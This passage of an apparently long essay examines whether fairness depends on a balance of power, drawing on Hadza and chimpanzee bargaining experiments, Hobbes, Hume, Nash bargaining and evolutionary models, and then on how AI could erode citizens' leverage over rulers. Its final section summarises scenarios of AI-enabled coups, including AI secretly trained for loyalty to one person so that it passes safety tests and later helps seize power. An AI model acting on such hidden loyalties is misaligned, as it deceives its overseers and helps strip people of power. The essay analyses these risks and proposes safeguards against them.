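| 1998 | 20% | 10% | 33% | 20% | 24% |
| 2002 | 26% | 0% | 26% | 10% | 65% |

Subtracting the dictator gift from the ultimatum offer measures the strategic part of the offer only where proposers raise their offers to avoid refusals. For 2002, the subtraction would suggest that no part of the offer was strategic, even though responders refused about two thirds of the offers and proposers had good reason to fear refusal. Marlowe calculated that, given how responders answered, a 10% offer earned proposers the most on average, so many proposers may have been strategic and still offered very little.

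Marlowe also ran a game with a third player, who could punish a dictator for giving too little. For every $100 the other two had to divide, the third player received $50 and could give up $10 of it to make the dictator lose $30. Only 27% of the Hadza said they would punish a dictator who gave nothing at all, and most of the others couldn't see why they should. When Marlowe asked what people do about a stingy campmate, the most common answer was "We move away from them". The Hadza in these games defended their own share but mostly didn't punish on others' behalf, which is closer to Erdal and Whiten's counterdominance than to Boehm's united rank and file.

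### Private choices among the Hadza

People in a Hadza camp ask for or take shares of each other's food all the time, but none of these games let players do this. Smith and colleagues added the option in their study of the Hadza, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026.

*Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment with 117 Hadza adults, who took part one at a time, away from the rest of the camp. Each participant saw a photograph of themselves and a face-down photograph of a real member of their camp. A coin flip decided whether the participant began with eight tokens and the campmate with four, or the reverse. Each token stood for dried banana chips, which the Hadza like. The participant could move any number of tokens in either direction, or none, and the campmate would never know who had decided.

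| Participant's choice | Started with 8 tokens | Started with 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some away | 40.9% | about 20% |
| Took some | 30% | 58.8% |
| Changed nothing | about 29% | about 20% |

Across both conditions, participants gave in 31% of decisions and took in 43%. The most common choice, whichever pile a participant started with, was to take everything. According to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, this happened more than 21% of the time.

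People who started ahead rarely ended up equal with their campmates. The results came close to the equality of real Hadza food sharing only when participants started behind and could take tokens. Even then, many took more than they needed to become equal. A group's average can also be close to an equal split when nobody chooses one. For example, if three participants each kept only their original four tokens and another took all twelve, they would hold an average of six, exactly half.

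The design also tests Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which assumes that people care only about the final amounts. Contrary to that assumption, the starting point had a strong effect, even though participants in both conditions could divide the twelve tokens in any way. Some participants evidently treated the tokens on a photograph as belonging to that person, at least enough to hesitate before moving them.

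This is strong evidence that a society can share food very evenly even when most of its members don't privately want equality. Smith and colleagues suggest that demands from those who have less, or norms that others enforce, could maintain the sharing. The study is weaker evidence that the Hadza lack a sense of fairness, because about two in five of those who started ahead gave something to a person who could never thank them. In Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026), lead researcher Kristopher Smith emphasises how much people varied. Some who already had less gave part of it away.

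The experiment also differed from camp life in ways that probably affected the results. By design, nobody from the camp was watching, so the usual penalties for greed were absent and taking everything was much easier than it would be in the open. The experiment also used banana chips rather than meat. In *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared* (2017), Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues found that Poles and the Tsimane' of Bolivia divided cash, food and household objects much alike in the dictator game, which suggests that the choice of goods matters little. The Hadza may be different. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, who worked on the Hadza experiment, says in Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) that the Hadza think very differently about sharing cash or grain than about sharing meat. Smith and colleagues hope to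 compare the same people's choices in games with their sharing over time, which would be the best check.

Hadza with more experience of schools, wage labour and life outside their own territory were somewhat less willing to take from people who had more. Henrich and colleagues found larger gifts where people were more involved in markets. The two findings are compatible if markets teach people to respect what others hold and to deal fairly with strangers. Such norms would reduce inequality in a society that reaches equality by giving, but may increase it among people who reach equality by taking.

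Local custom also affects how much the Hadza give. In another experiment, Coren Apicella, who also worked on the token study, gave each player four straws of honey. Players could keep the straws or put them into a common pool, which the researchers tripled and divided equally. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports that people who had moved to a new camp contributed about as much as its other members did, which would not be expected if each person's willingness to share were fixed.

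### Ultimatum games with chimpanzees

In 2007, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello used a simplified ultimatum game to test whether chimpanzees are sensitive to fairness. One chimpanzee chose between two trays of raisins, for example one with eight for itself and two for its partner, and another with five for each. The partner could then help pull the chosen tray within reach or refuse, in which case neither got any. Proposers mostly chose the tray that was best for themselves, and responders accepted nearly any offer above zero.

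In 2013 Darby Proctor and colleagues reported that chimpanzees do play fair. Their six chimpanzees chose between two tokens, one for an equal split of food and the other for a split that favoured the chooser. When the partner had to help exchange the token for food, the choosers switched towards the equal split, as human children did in the same study. When the partner's help was unnecessary, both species tended to choose selfishly. This would be a simple form of strategic fairness.

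However, no partner in the 2013 study refused anything. Choosers thus had no experience in the game that would make an unequal offer seem risky, and it is hard to say what they were responding to. They may have brought expectations from daily life, where an unhappy partner can make trouble, or the tokens may have confused them. In a 2012 experiment by Ingrid Kaiser, Jensen and colleagues, chimpanzees and bonobos could steal food from their partners before the partners decided, and the victims still seldom refused what was left. Experiments in more than one laboratory have thus found that chimpanzees rarely give up food to punish an unfair partner. Researchers still disagree about whether proposers care about fairness, and the 2013 study tested too few chimpanzees (six) to settle the question.

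Other experiments test whether apes and monkeys object when a partner gets something better. Usually, an animal trades a token to the experimenter for a piece of food, then sees its partner get better food for the same task. Capuchin monkeys sometimes refused the poorer food, and *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* reports a similar reaction in bonobos. But refusing here is like refusing in the impunity game, because the partner keeps its treat. The animal that refuses ends up even further behind, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula would never predict a refusal. *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* supports another explanation, that the animal is disappointed in a human who could have given it something better and didn't.

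### Evidence for a sincere preference

Some people give even when experimenters try to remove every reward for giving. In Hoffman's dictator game, a third of the dictators left money in envelopes that nobody could trace to them, and two in five Hadza with the larger pile gave to a campmate who would never find out. Strategy explains these gifts poorly, unless people carry over habits from ordinary life, where nobody can be sure a secret will keep. Even then, the feelings behind the gifts may be sincere.

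Bystanders who give up money to punish unfairness to others are stronger evidence of a concern for fairness, because they gain nothing from the money the offender loses. Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found in 2004 that around 60% of bystanders in their Swiss experiments punished dictators who gave less than half. Among the Hadza, only 27% punished dictators who gave nothing. In Henrich and colleagues' 15 populations, people in larger communities were more willing to punish. Their explanation is that reputation deters cheating in a small camp, where everybody hears about a cheat, while a town needs people who will punish strangers. Robert Kurzban and colleagues found in 2007 that bystanders punished more when other people would learn what they had done. Some of the 60% may therefore have punished out of concern for their reputation, although some bystanders punished even when their choices were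 anonymous.

Children are useful to study because they have had less time to learn what adults expect. In a common test, an experimenter offers two children a division of sweets or stickers. One child can accept or refuse it, and if that child refuses, neither gets anything. In *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness*, the offer was four stickers for the deciding child and one for the other. Earlier experiments of this kind found that by the age of seven to nine, children refuse such divisions even when they would get the larger share. Younger children object mainly to getting less.

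In 2015, Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of children in seven societies. In all seven, children came to refuse divisions that gave them less than the other child. They refused divisions that gave them more only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and mostly at older ages. Objecting to a smaller share therefore seems to develop almost everywhere, as one would expect of people who have to defend their interests. Because children object to a larger share later and in fewer places, that objection probably depends much more on what adults teach and reward.

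## Whether fairness depends on a rough balance of power

People who share when nobody could punish or thank them may still have come to value fairness because others could usually hurt them or leave. The argument that fairness depends on a rough balance of power has three steps:

1. Fair norms arise where each party can seriously harm the others or do without them, because nobody can impose unequal terms without risking a serious loss.
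2. People keep following the norms for the same reason, since anyone who breaks them can expect retaliation or desertion.
3. If one party becomes so strong that the others can neither hurt it nor deprive it of anything it needs, it will therefore stop treating them fairly.

Foragers' treatment of bullies and rulers' concessions to soldiers and taxpayers mostly support the first step. The second step is the weakest, because a custom can outlast its original cause.

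### Hobbes and Hume on equal strength

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are naturally about equal, because even "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest" by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. The foragers Boehm described killed bullies in both ways.

Hobbes thought equality alone would lead to conflict rather than fairness. If two people of similar ability want the same thing, both hope to get it, and each has reason to strike first. But in his view, fear of death also gives everyone a reason to give up the right to take whatever he wants, provided the others do too. Hobbes thought this agreement would hold only under a common power that everyone feared. Foragers who enforce sharing without a ruler are evidence against that last claim.

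In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that people agree to set up a government because none of them can rule the rest by force. If there had been a man of "Power Irresistible", he wrote, there would have been no reason for that man not to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes was explaining God's right to rule, which he derived from God's power, not from people's gratitude for being created.

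David Hume reached a similar conclusion by asking when justice is useful. In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he argues that rules of property would be pointless if everything were abundant or if everyone cared for others as much as for themselves. In a famine or a shipwreck, people would ignore the rules to survive. Justice is therefore useful between these extremes, where goods are limited and people are somewhat selfish.

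Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, and that they could own nothing, since they would have to give up whatever we wanted. He would not call our dealings with them society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

He gave three real examples. People treat animals this way. Europeans were tempted to think they stood in the same position towards Native Americans, and threw off the restraints "of justice, and even of humanity". In many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery. Men acting together were strong enough to do this everywhere, but women could usually break up the men's alliance.

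Hume's American example undermines his reassurance about kindness, because by his own account kindness disappeared along with justice. His example of women shows that the weaker side can sometimes gain power by dividing the stronger one.

### The Nash bargain

John Nash, an American mathematician, published a formula in 1950 that shows how outside options could affect a division. Suppose two parties will share one unit of something if they agree. If they don't, the first gets *a* and the second gets *b*, counting anything that either could seize by force. Nash's solution gives the first party the share *x* that makes

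(*x* − *a*)(1 − *x* − *b*)

as large as possible, which is

*x* = (1 + *a* − *b*)/2

Each party gets its outside option plus half of whatever is left.

| Situation | Stronger party's option | Weaker party's option | Stronger party's share | Weaker party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal options | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One party has a much better alternative | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The stronger can safely seize 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
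| The same, but he risks an ambush | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The stronger can safely take everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the risk of an ambush is as bad for the stronger man as losing 0.6 units, so his option falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The weaker party's share rises from 0.1 to 0.4, although he has gained only the ability to do harm. This is Hobbes's point that the weakest can kill the strongest. In the last row, there is nothing left to bargain over.

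The formula doesn't explain why equals divide equally, because Nash assumed that they would. It may also exaggerate the effect of moderate differences in power. According to a rival theory, an outside option matters only if it is better than what its holder would get without it. Someone with an option of 0.4 would still get half, and someone with 0.6 would get 0.6 instead of 0.75. In a 1989 experiment by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, bargainers behaved more as the rival theory predicts. An equal split could therefore survive a fair amount of inequality in power, but under both theories a party that can take everything keeps everything.

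### When the weak can choose their partners

In 2011 Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard showed how equal division could evolve if people can refuse a bad offer and find someone else. In their model, each person in a new pair is equally likely to make the offer. Someone who refuses can therefore expect to get half on average from the next partner, whatever the usual offer is. If finding a new partner takes no time or effort, nobody should accept less than half.

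Strong people, however, may usually be the ones who set the terms. Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, let the stronger of two partners always make the offer. Suppose that a fraction *x* of the population is weak, and that refusing an offer reduces the value of the next deal to a fraction δ. A weak person then accepts anything worth at least δ*W*, where *W* is what he gets on average. He averages a half with weak partners and gets δ*W* from strong ones, so

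*W* = *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)δ*W*

Solving for *W* gives the offer that a strong person has to make:

δ*W* = δ*x* / [2 − 2(1 − *x*)δ]

| Share of the population that is weak | Refusing loses 1% | Refusing loses 10% | Refusing loses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

When changing partners is easy, a weak person can refuse a strong one and wait for another weak one, so the strong have to offer nearly half. In simulations, near-equal offers evolved even when only 5% of the population was weak, and in populations as small as 50. When changing partners was difficult, strong individuals offered very little.

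Debove and colleagues present this as fairness that does not depend on power, but strength in their model only decides who makes the offer. A strong person can't force anyone to deal with him or stop the weak from dealing with one another, and they say that fairness could not evolve if he could. They argue that guarding other people's dealings would take most of his time. That is plausible in a forager camp but less so for a ruler with police, or for the owner of the only good fishing place. In the model, two weak partners also produce as much as a weak and a strong one. If the strong partner's help were necessary, a weak person could not get a better offer by threatening to wait for another weak partner.

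The model therefore fits the argument from power, provided that power includes the ability to leave. *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game* (Takesue, Ozawa and Morikawa, 2016) reports a similar result for larger groups. In its simulations, a proposer divided a sum between himself and two responders. He favoured the responder most like him when players seldom changed partners, but treated both fairly when they changed often.

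Partner choice can lead to inequality. Debove, Baumard and André (2017) found in *On the evolutionary origins of equity* that it favours dividing benefits in proportion to each partner's contribution, so those who contribute little get little. *Partner choice in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* describes an experiment with 336 people in groups of eight, whose members differed in wealth and productivity. Choosing partners can widen resource gaps in such groups, because the better-off may team up and leave out the rest.

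People's sense of fairness also goes beyond what partner choice predicts. In commentaries on a wider version of the theory, DeScioli (2013) objected that people often consider prices unfair even when supply and demand set them. In a 1986 survey by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, for example, 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Warneken (2013), in *From partner choice to equity*, pointed out that people help the needy even when the needy would get less on merit, which is hard to explain if fairness evolved to attract productive partners.

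One reply to the view that fairness depends on a balance of power is that helping the needy makes a person look like a good partner. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, found that people preferred a poor but fair partner to a rich but stingy one, especially when wealth was unstable. This gives people a reason to be fair in general, but only while they need others to choose them as partners.

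### Whether norms outlast the balance of power

People also internalise norms and then follow them without calculating whether they will benefit. In *The Perpetual Struggle* (2022), the philosopher Allen Buchanan lists several ways such commitments help people act together. Some people contribute without weighing the losses. Others see that shirking would benefit them but keep a promise anyway. Shared norms also help people agree on one plan when several would work.

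Secret gifts in dictator games are evidence that some people internalise norms of sharing, but the givers grew up among people who could punish or avoid them. The games therefore can't show whether their grandchildren would still share if nobody had been able to punish the family for fifty years. If each generation passed on nine tenths of a norm's strength and nothing renewed it, about half would remain after seven generations, so the norm would seem permanent to anyone living under it. Nobody has measured the real rate, and parents could pass on a norm at full strength.

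Hume's American example suggests that fairness can also lapse through exclusion. The colonists still respected contracts and property among themselves, but they did not think they owed the same to Native Americans. A powerful group can remain sincerely fair to its own members while treating everyone else badly, so evidence that people have internalised fairness does not show whom they will treat fairly.

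### When the powerful protected the powerless

Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807, and of slavery in most of its colonies from 1834, is probably the strongest evidence against the third step. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2% of its national income a year for about sixty years. Buchanan notes that abolitionists used the idea of natural rights mainly to persuade free people to act on behalf of slaves.

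However, the slaves had some power. Those in Haiti had defeated their masters and the French army by 1804, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped convince Parliament that slavery could not last. Abolitionists were also free citizens who could organise petitions and vote, and the planters they opposed had to obey Parliament. Moral objections to slavery mattered, but they took effect through institutions in which many people already had some power.

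Animals are closer to Hume's imagined creatures because they can't organise resistance. People have passed laws against cruelty to them, which fits his prediction of kindness without justice. But people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of which have lived in cramped conditions. Animals don't reason as Hume's creatures do, though, so people might treat powerless beings better if those beings could argue with them.

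### Morality as a weapon

Buchanan also questions whether power and morality are separate enough for one to depend on the other. He describes a continuing struggle between people who want to control others and people who resist. Moral claims help both sides recruit allies and divide their opponents. Kings claimed a divine right to rule, while their opponents claimed natural rights. Rulers who convince their subjects that their power is rightful need to use less force.

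Concessions made for strategic reasons can have unexpected effects. Medieval aristocrats who needed money granted liberties to towns, which became refuges for runaway serfs. The serfs who stayed could bargain for better terms by threatening to leave. Soviet leaders signed the Helsinki Accords in 1975 to gain recognition of their territory, and dissidents used the human rights clauses against them.

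On this account, the balance of power in a forager camp partly results from morality. A camp can resist a bully only if its members trust one another to join in, and Buchanan thinks shared norms explain why humans do this better than other apes. Fairness and a balance of power would then support each other.

This objection works well against any version of the argument that treats power as mere physical strength, but less well against the third step. Moral claims can weaken rulers who need allies, soldiers or obedient subjects, but they could affect a ruler who needed none of these only through his own conscience. Buchanan argues that moral appeals must have some effect, though not that they decide who wins. His reasons are that people keep using them and that some survive while others die out. But an idea such as divine right may have died out because kings lost power for other reasons.

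### Philosophers who reject Hume's conclusion

Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, objected that people can have rights under rules they had no part in making. Adults' laws protect children, for example. She thought it more charitable to read Hume as saying that the weak can't depend on such protection. Baier also noted that equal power was not among the conditions for justice in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, and argued that he added it after thinking about relations between men and women.

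Other philosophers reject the idea that justice is a bargain for mutual advantage. Brian Barry argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that rules are just if people could reasonably accept them whatever their bargaining power. Martha Nussbaum objected in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that theories based on rough equality of power leave out people with severe disabilities, foreigners in poor countries and animals, whose dignity gives them claims of justice. David Gauthier, by contrast, accepted in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a morality based on mutual benefit does not cover those who can offer nothing in return.

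Barry and Nussbaum may well be right about what the strong owe the weak, but their arguments do not show how the strong will behave, because people do not always meet their obligations. The arguments could still affect behaviour if enough powerful people found them convincing, as the abolitionists' arguments did.

### Whether fairness is a recurrent result of intelligence

Convergence is the idea that intelligent social life tends to produce fairness. The main evidence for it is that egalitarian societies occur in Africa, Australia, the Arctic and the Americas, among peoples who had long been separated and lived in very different climates. But these peoples all belong to one species and have similar minds, weapons and capacity for language. In biology, the best evidence that a trait arises repeatedly comes from distant lineages, such as octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved similar eyes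 separately.

Humans are the only known species in which whole groups deliberately prevent anyone from becoming dominant. Some other species have flat hierarchies for different reasons, such as scattered food, the danger of fighting or the ease of leaving. Female bonobos act together against males but still have ranks among themselves. Not all human societies are egalitarian either. Those on America's northwest coast, for example, had nobles and slaves.

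Game theory gives some support for convergence. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim part of a prize, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the total. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) gives a version in which players share 10 units and can claim 3, 5 or 7. If everyone claims 5, a player who switches to 3 gets less and one who switches to 7 gets nothing. Fair division is therefore stable even among players with no sense of fairness.

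But a mixture of greedy and modest players is also stable. If 43% claim 3 and 57% claim 7, both types average 3, because greedy players often meet one another and get nothing. Someone who claimed 5 would average only about 2.1. When the philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated a similar game in the 1990s, about 62% of random starting points led to equal division. Equal division becomes more likely if similar players tend to meet. With claims of 3, 5 and 7, a few players who claim 5 can start to spread in the mixture if more than about 17% of everyone's encounters are with their own type and the rest are random.

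The result changes when players can see that they belong to different groups, such as men and women or nobles and commoners. If one group always claims 7 from the other, which always claims 3, nobody can do better by changing their claim alone. This arrangement can last even if both groups are equally intelligent and strong, so a balance of power does not guarantee equal division, though equal division is common among similar players.

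## AI and the power of ordinary people over their rulers

No citizen can match the force of a modern government, but a government needs millions of citizens to work, pay taxes and carry out its orders. This gives them bargaining power, because they could stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that artificial intelligence could remove this bargaining power even if no AI system or person ever tried to seize power.

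### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence people exert on large institutions deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike, from the influence they have just by being necessary. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Companies therefore mostly have to employ people and sell things that people want. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

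Competition could remove ordinary people's power over their rulers one decision at a time. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI undercuts a firm that doesn't, and a country that automates its army gains an advantage over its rivals. As wages shrink, workers have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money lobbying against limits on it.

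Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear because their communities could not compete with others. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable and may even be richer than today, but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford to live. Even the milder outcome would leave ordinary people dependent on the goodwill of whoever still had power.

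### Which popular sanctions AI could weaken

Kulveit and colleagues describe how the state depends on its citizens for revenue, security and law. Each kind of dependence gives citizens something they can withhold.

| What the state needs | What people can do | How AI could weaken this |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in the economy | strike | machines keep producing |
| Taxes | refuse to pay | taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages |
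| Officials and judges | delay or refuse orders | software carries out the orders |
| Police and soldiers | refuse to shoot, or change sides | automated surveillance and weapons need fewer people |
| A population that mostly obeys | protest or revolt | AI systems identify organisers early |

Suppose a government gets 80 of its 100 units of revenue from taxes on its citizens' wages and spending. If a quarter of the citizens refuse to pay, it loses 20 units. If AI companies come to provide 90 of the 100 units and citizens the other 10, the same refusal costs the government only 2.5.

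Disobedience works because rulers need many people to carry out their orders. Suppose an illegal order needs ten officers to carry it out, any one of them can stop it, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If obedient AI systems replace eight of the officers, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%. Real officers influence one another, so the figures are only illustrative.

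Rulers also have to avoid angering their soldiers' families and neighbourhoods, which automated forces don't have. Citizens may also find the courts harder to use if AI systems draft and interpret laws too complex for people to follow without AI's help.

Some people would still have leverage as long as machines needed them. The engineers who run data centres or repair military drones could strike or refuse orders, but there are far fewer of them than taxpayers or soldiers, so a ruler could more easily buy their loyalty.

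### Seizing power with loyal AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster and more deliberate route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Someone who wants to seize power today needs many helpers. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree within hours.

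Davidson and his co-authors think AI could remove the need for such helpers in three ways. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train systems to be loyal to him, so that they pass every safety test and later help him take over. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons far better than anyone else.

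Davidson and his co-authors describe somebody who breaks the rules to take power, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account, elected governments and law-abiding companies can produce a similar result without intending to. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, auditors to check those systems for secret loyalties, and governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would do much less against the gradual process Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a robot army that obeys the law still makes citizens unnecessary as soldiers, and those in power can change the law.

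The gradual process could also make a coup easier. When a government replaces officials or soldiers with AI, even if only for efficiency, fewer people are left who could refuse to take part.

### What oil states show

The closest existing comparison is oil. A rentier state lives largely on income from something like oil, so it needs less from its citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

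*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares states that would live on taxes from AI to oil states, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public jobs, subsidies and free health care. Their citizens have had material benefits without much say in government. Oil states therefore support the worry that people can lose political power more than the worry that rulers will let them starve.

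Political scientists have published hundreds of studies of the "political resource curse", the claim that natural resource wealth harms a country's politics. Ross (2013) reviewed these studies in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He also linked oil to the outbreak of violent conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions.

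Many of these studies compared different countries, which can mislead because something lasting about a country, such as its colonial history, could make it both autocratic and dependent on oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no evidence that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy.

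Andersen and Ross replied that this may be right for the period before the 1970s, but that there has been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments there gained control of it in the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect autocrats once they had the money, as we would expect from the argument about AI.

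In *Crude Democracy*, the political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil can both harm and help democracy. Oil makes power more valuable to hold, so rulers fight harder to keep it. But a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, who then have less reason to fear giving the poor a vote. AI revenue could reduce that fear in the same way.

Ross's finding is about how long autocracies last, not whether democracies collapse. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison therefore gives more reason to worry about people who already live under autocrats than about citizens of established democracies.

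In one respect, though, the danger from AI may be greater than the example of oil states suggests, because those states still need people to pump the oil and guard their rulers. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's oil exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, which ended the monarchy. A state with capable enough AI might not need such workers or soldiers.

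### Whether people would keep their income and the vote

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that income would still go to human beings. If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, everything they produce belongs to the people who own the capital. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily and give the money to people.

This protects humanity as a whole better than it protects most people. Suppose ten people have a combined income of 100. Wages make up 60 and are split equally, and the other 40 comes from capital that one of them owns. The owner gets 46 and the others 6 each, for a Gini coefficient of 0.36. If all 100 then goes to capital, the owner gets everything and the coefficient rises to 0.9, the maximum for ten people, even though the human share of income is still 100%.

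The critic accepts this, and thinks power really could become concentrated if states lost their incentive to look after citizens. The critic disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether the owners and rulers would lose control too. The critic doubts they would, because a few dozen leaders with honest AI advisers would see the danger and could agree to avoid it. Citizens could still lose their power over rulers even if the critic is right.

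Owning capital may also protect people's power less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Redistribution raises a different problem, because people who live on state payments depend on the state more than it depends on them. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund of oil money. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans could still vote against him, and the vote would matter even more in a country where most people lived on such payments.

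But a vote constrains a ruler only if he has to leave when he loses. At present he usually does, partly because officials, judges and soldiers would stop obeying him if he stayed. If AI systems replaced these people, whether he left would depend on whose orders the systems followed. A strong tradition of accepting defeat might last a long time without the threat of disobedience, though nobody knows how long.

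Both sides suggest giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. These could help people understand laws and negotiate with officials, but a delegate's threat to withhold people's labour would carry no weight if nobody needed that labour.

### Whether dependence makes rulers serve people

The link between taxation and representation that Kulveit and colleagues rely on may be weak. Qin's conscripts, for example, gained no say in government. Ross's 2004 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 found that higher taxes alone did not make governments more democratic, but taxes that rose relative to public services did. People seem to demand a say when they think they get too little for their taxes. A state funded by AI revenue that offered generous services might face few demands for representation.

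Rulers who need people may try to control them instead of serving them. Kulveit and colleagues mention mass schooling as a response to states' need for their citizens. They cite, among other works, a 2022 article by Agustina Paglayan, but she argues that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

Even democracies may serve ordinary people less well than the argument assumes. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on policy independent of the preferences of the affluent and organised interests. Other researchers later used much of the same evidence and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine questions in ten, and that when they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more than half the time.

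Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people to some degree, so these findings do not refute their claim. If ordinary people have little influence over policy now, they have less to lose. They could still lose a more basic protection, which is that rulers who need workers and soldiers have to keep most people alive and reasonably healthy.

### Resistance while people are still needed

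Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways that one loss of influence leads to another, but few ways that a loss provokes people to reverse it. They also assume that automated security forces could contain a revolt. Jedlička expects organised conflict much earlier, between people who depend on AI companies for their living and people who have lost their work to AI. He notes that many of the workers at risk today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers displaced in the past.

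His own historical examples are mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023, when they went on strike for nearly five months and won rules that prevent studios from making them use AI or from treating its output as a writer's work. The studios still needed writers, so the strike was expensive for them.

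Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages of replacement, when strikes and refusals are still effective, and weaker for the later stages. The outcome may therefore depend on whether people react before they lose the means to do so.

Jobs may disappear too suddenly for people to understand the problem and respond. The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* thinks a slow process would give them time to do so. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and machines can reduce their human staff gradually as AI improves, but where some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement can wipe out all the human firms at once. For example, if human firms make a product for $10 and machine firms make it for $10.10, a 2% fall in the machine firms' costs would let them undercut every human firm. Workers in such an industry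 might not notice their position weakening until it collapsed.

### How far replacement had gone by 2026

AI had not made workers in general unnecessary. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that firms were adopting AI faster and that investment was concentrated, especially in the United States, but projections showed work moving between occupations more than disappearing. These projections are weak evidence about the next decade because they can miss the kind of sudden change described in *Organizing Intelligence*.

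People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but their output drifts from what their human members value, human values could lose influence.

Governments have begun to automate some of their own work. According to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, the General Services Administration, which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, plans to automate a million hours of work a year, equal to about 500 full-time jobs. The agency had already cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024, so AI can't explain most of the cuts, though it may make them easier to maintain.

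The change in warfare was larger. The same article describes the US military's Maven system, which uses AI to find targets and suggest strikes. A handful of operators can now do in seconds what took thousands of people two decades ago. The military identified more than 5,000 targets a day during the 2026 conflict with Iran, compared with fewer than 100 before it had Maven. The operators can still refuse, but far fewer people see each decision, and they have less time to question it.

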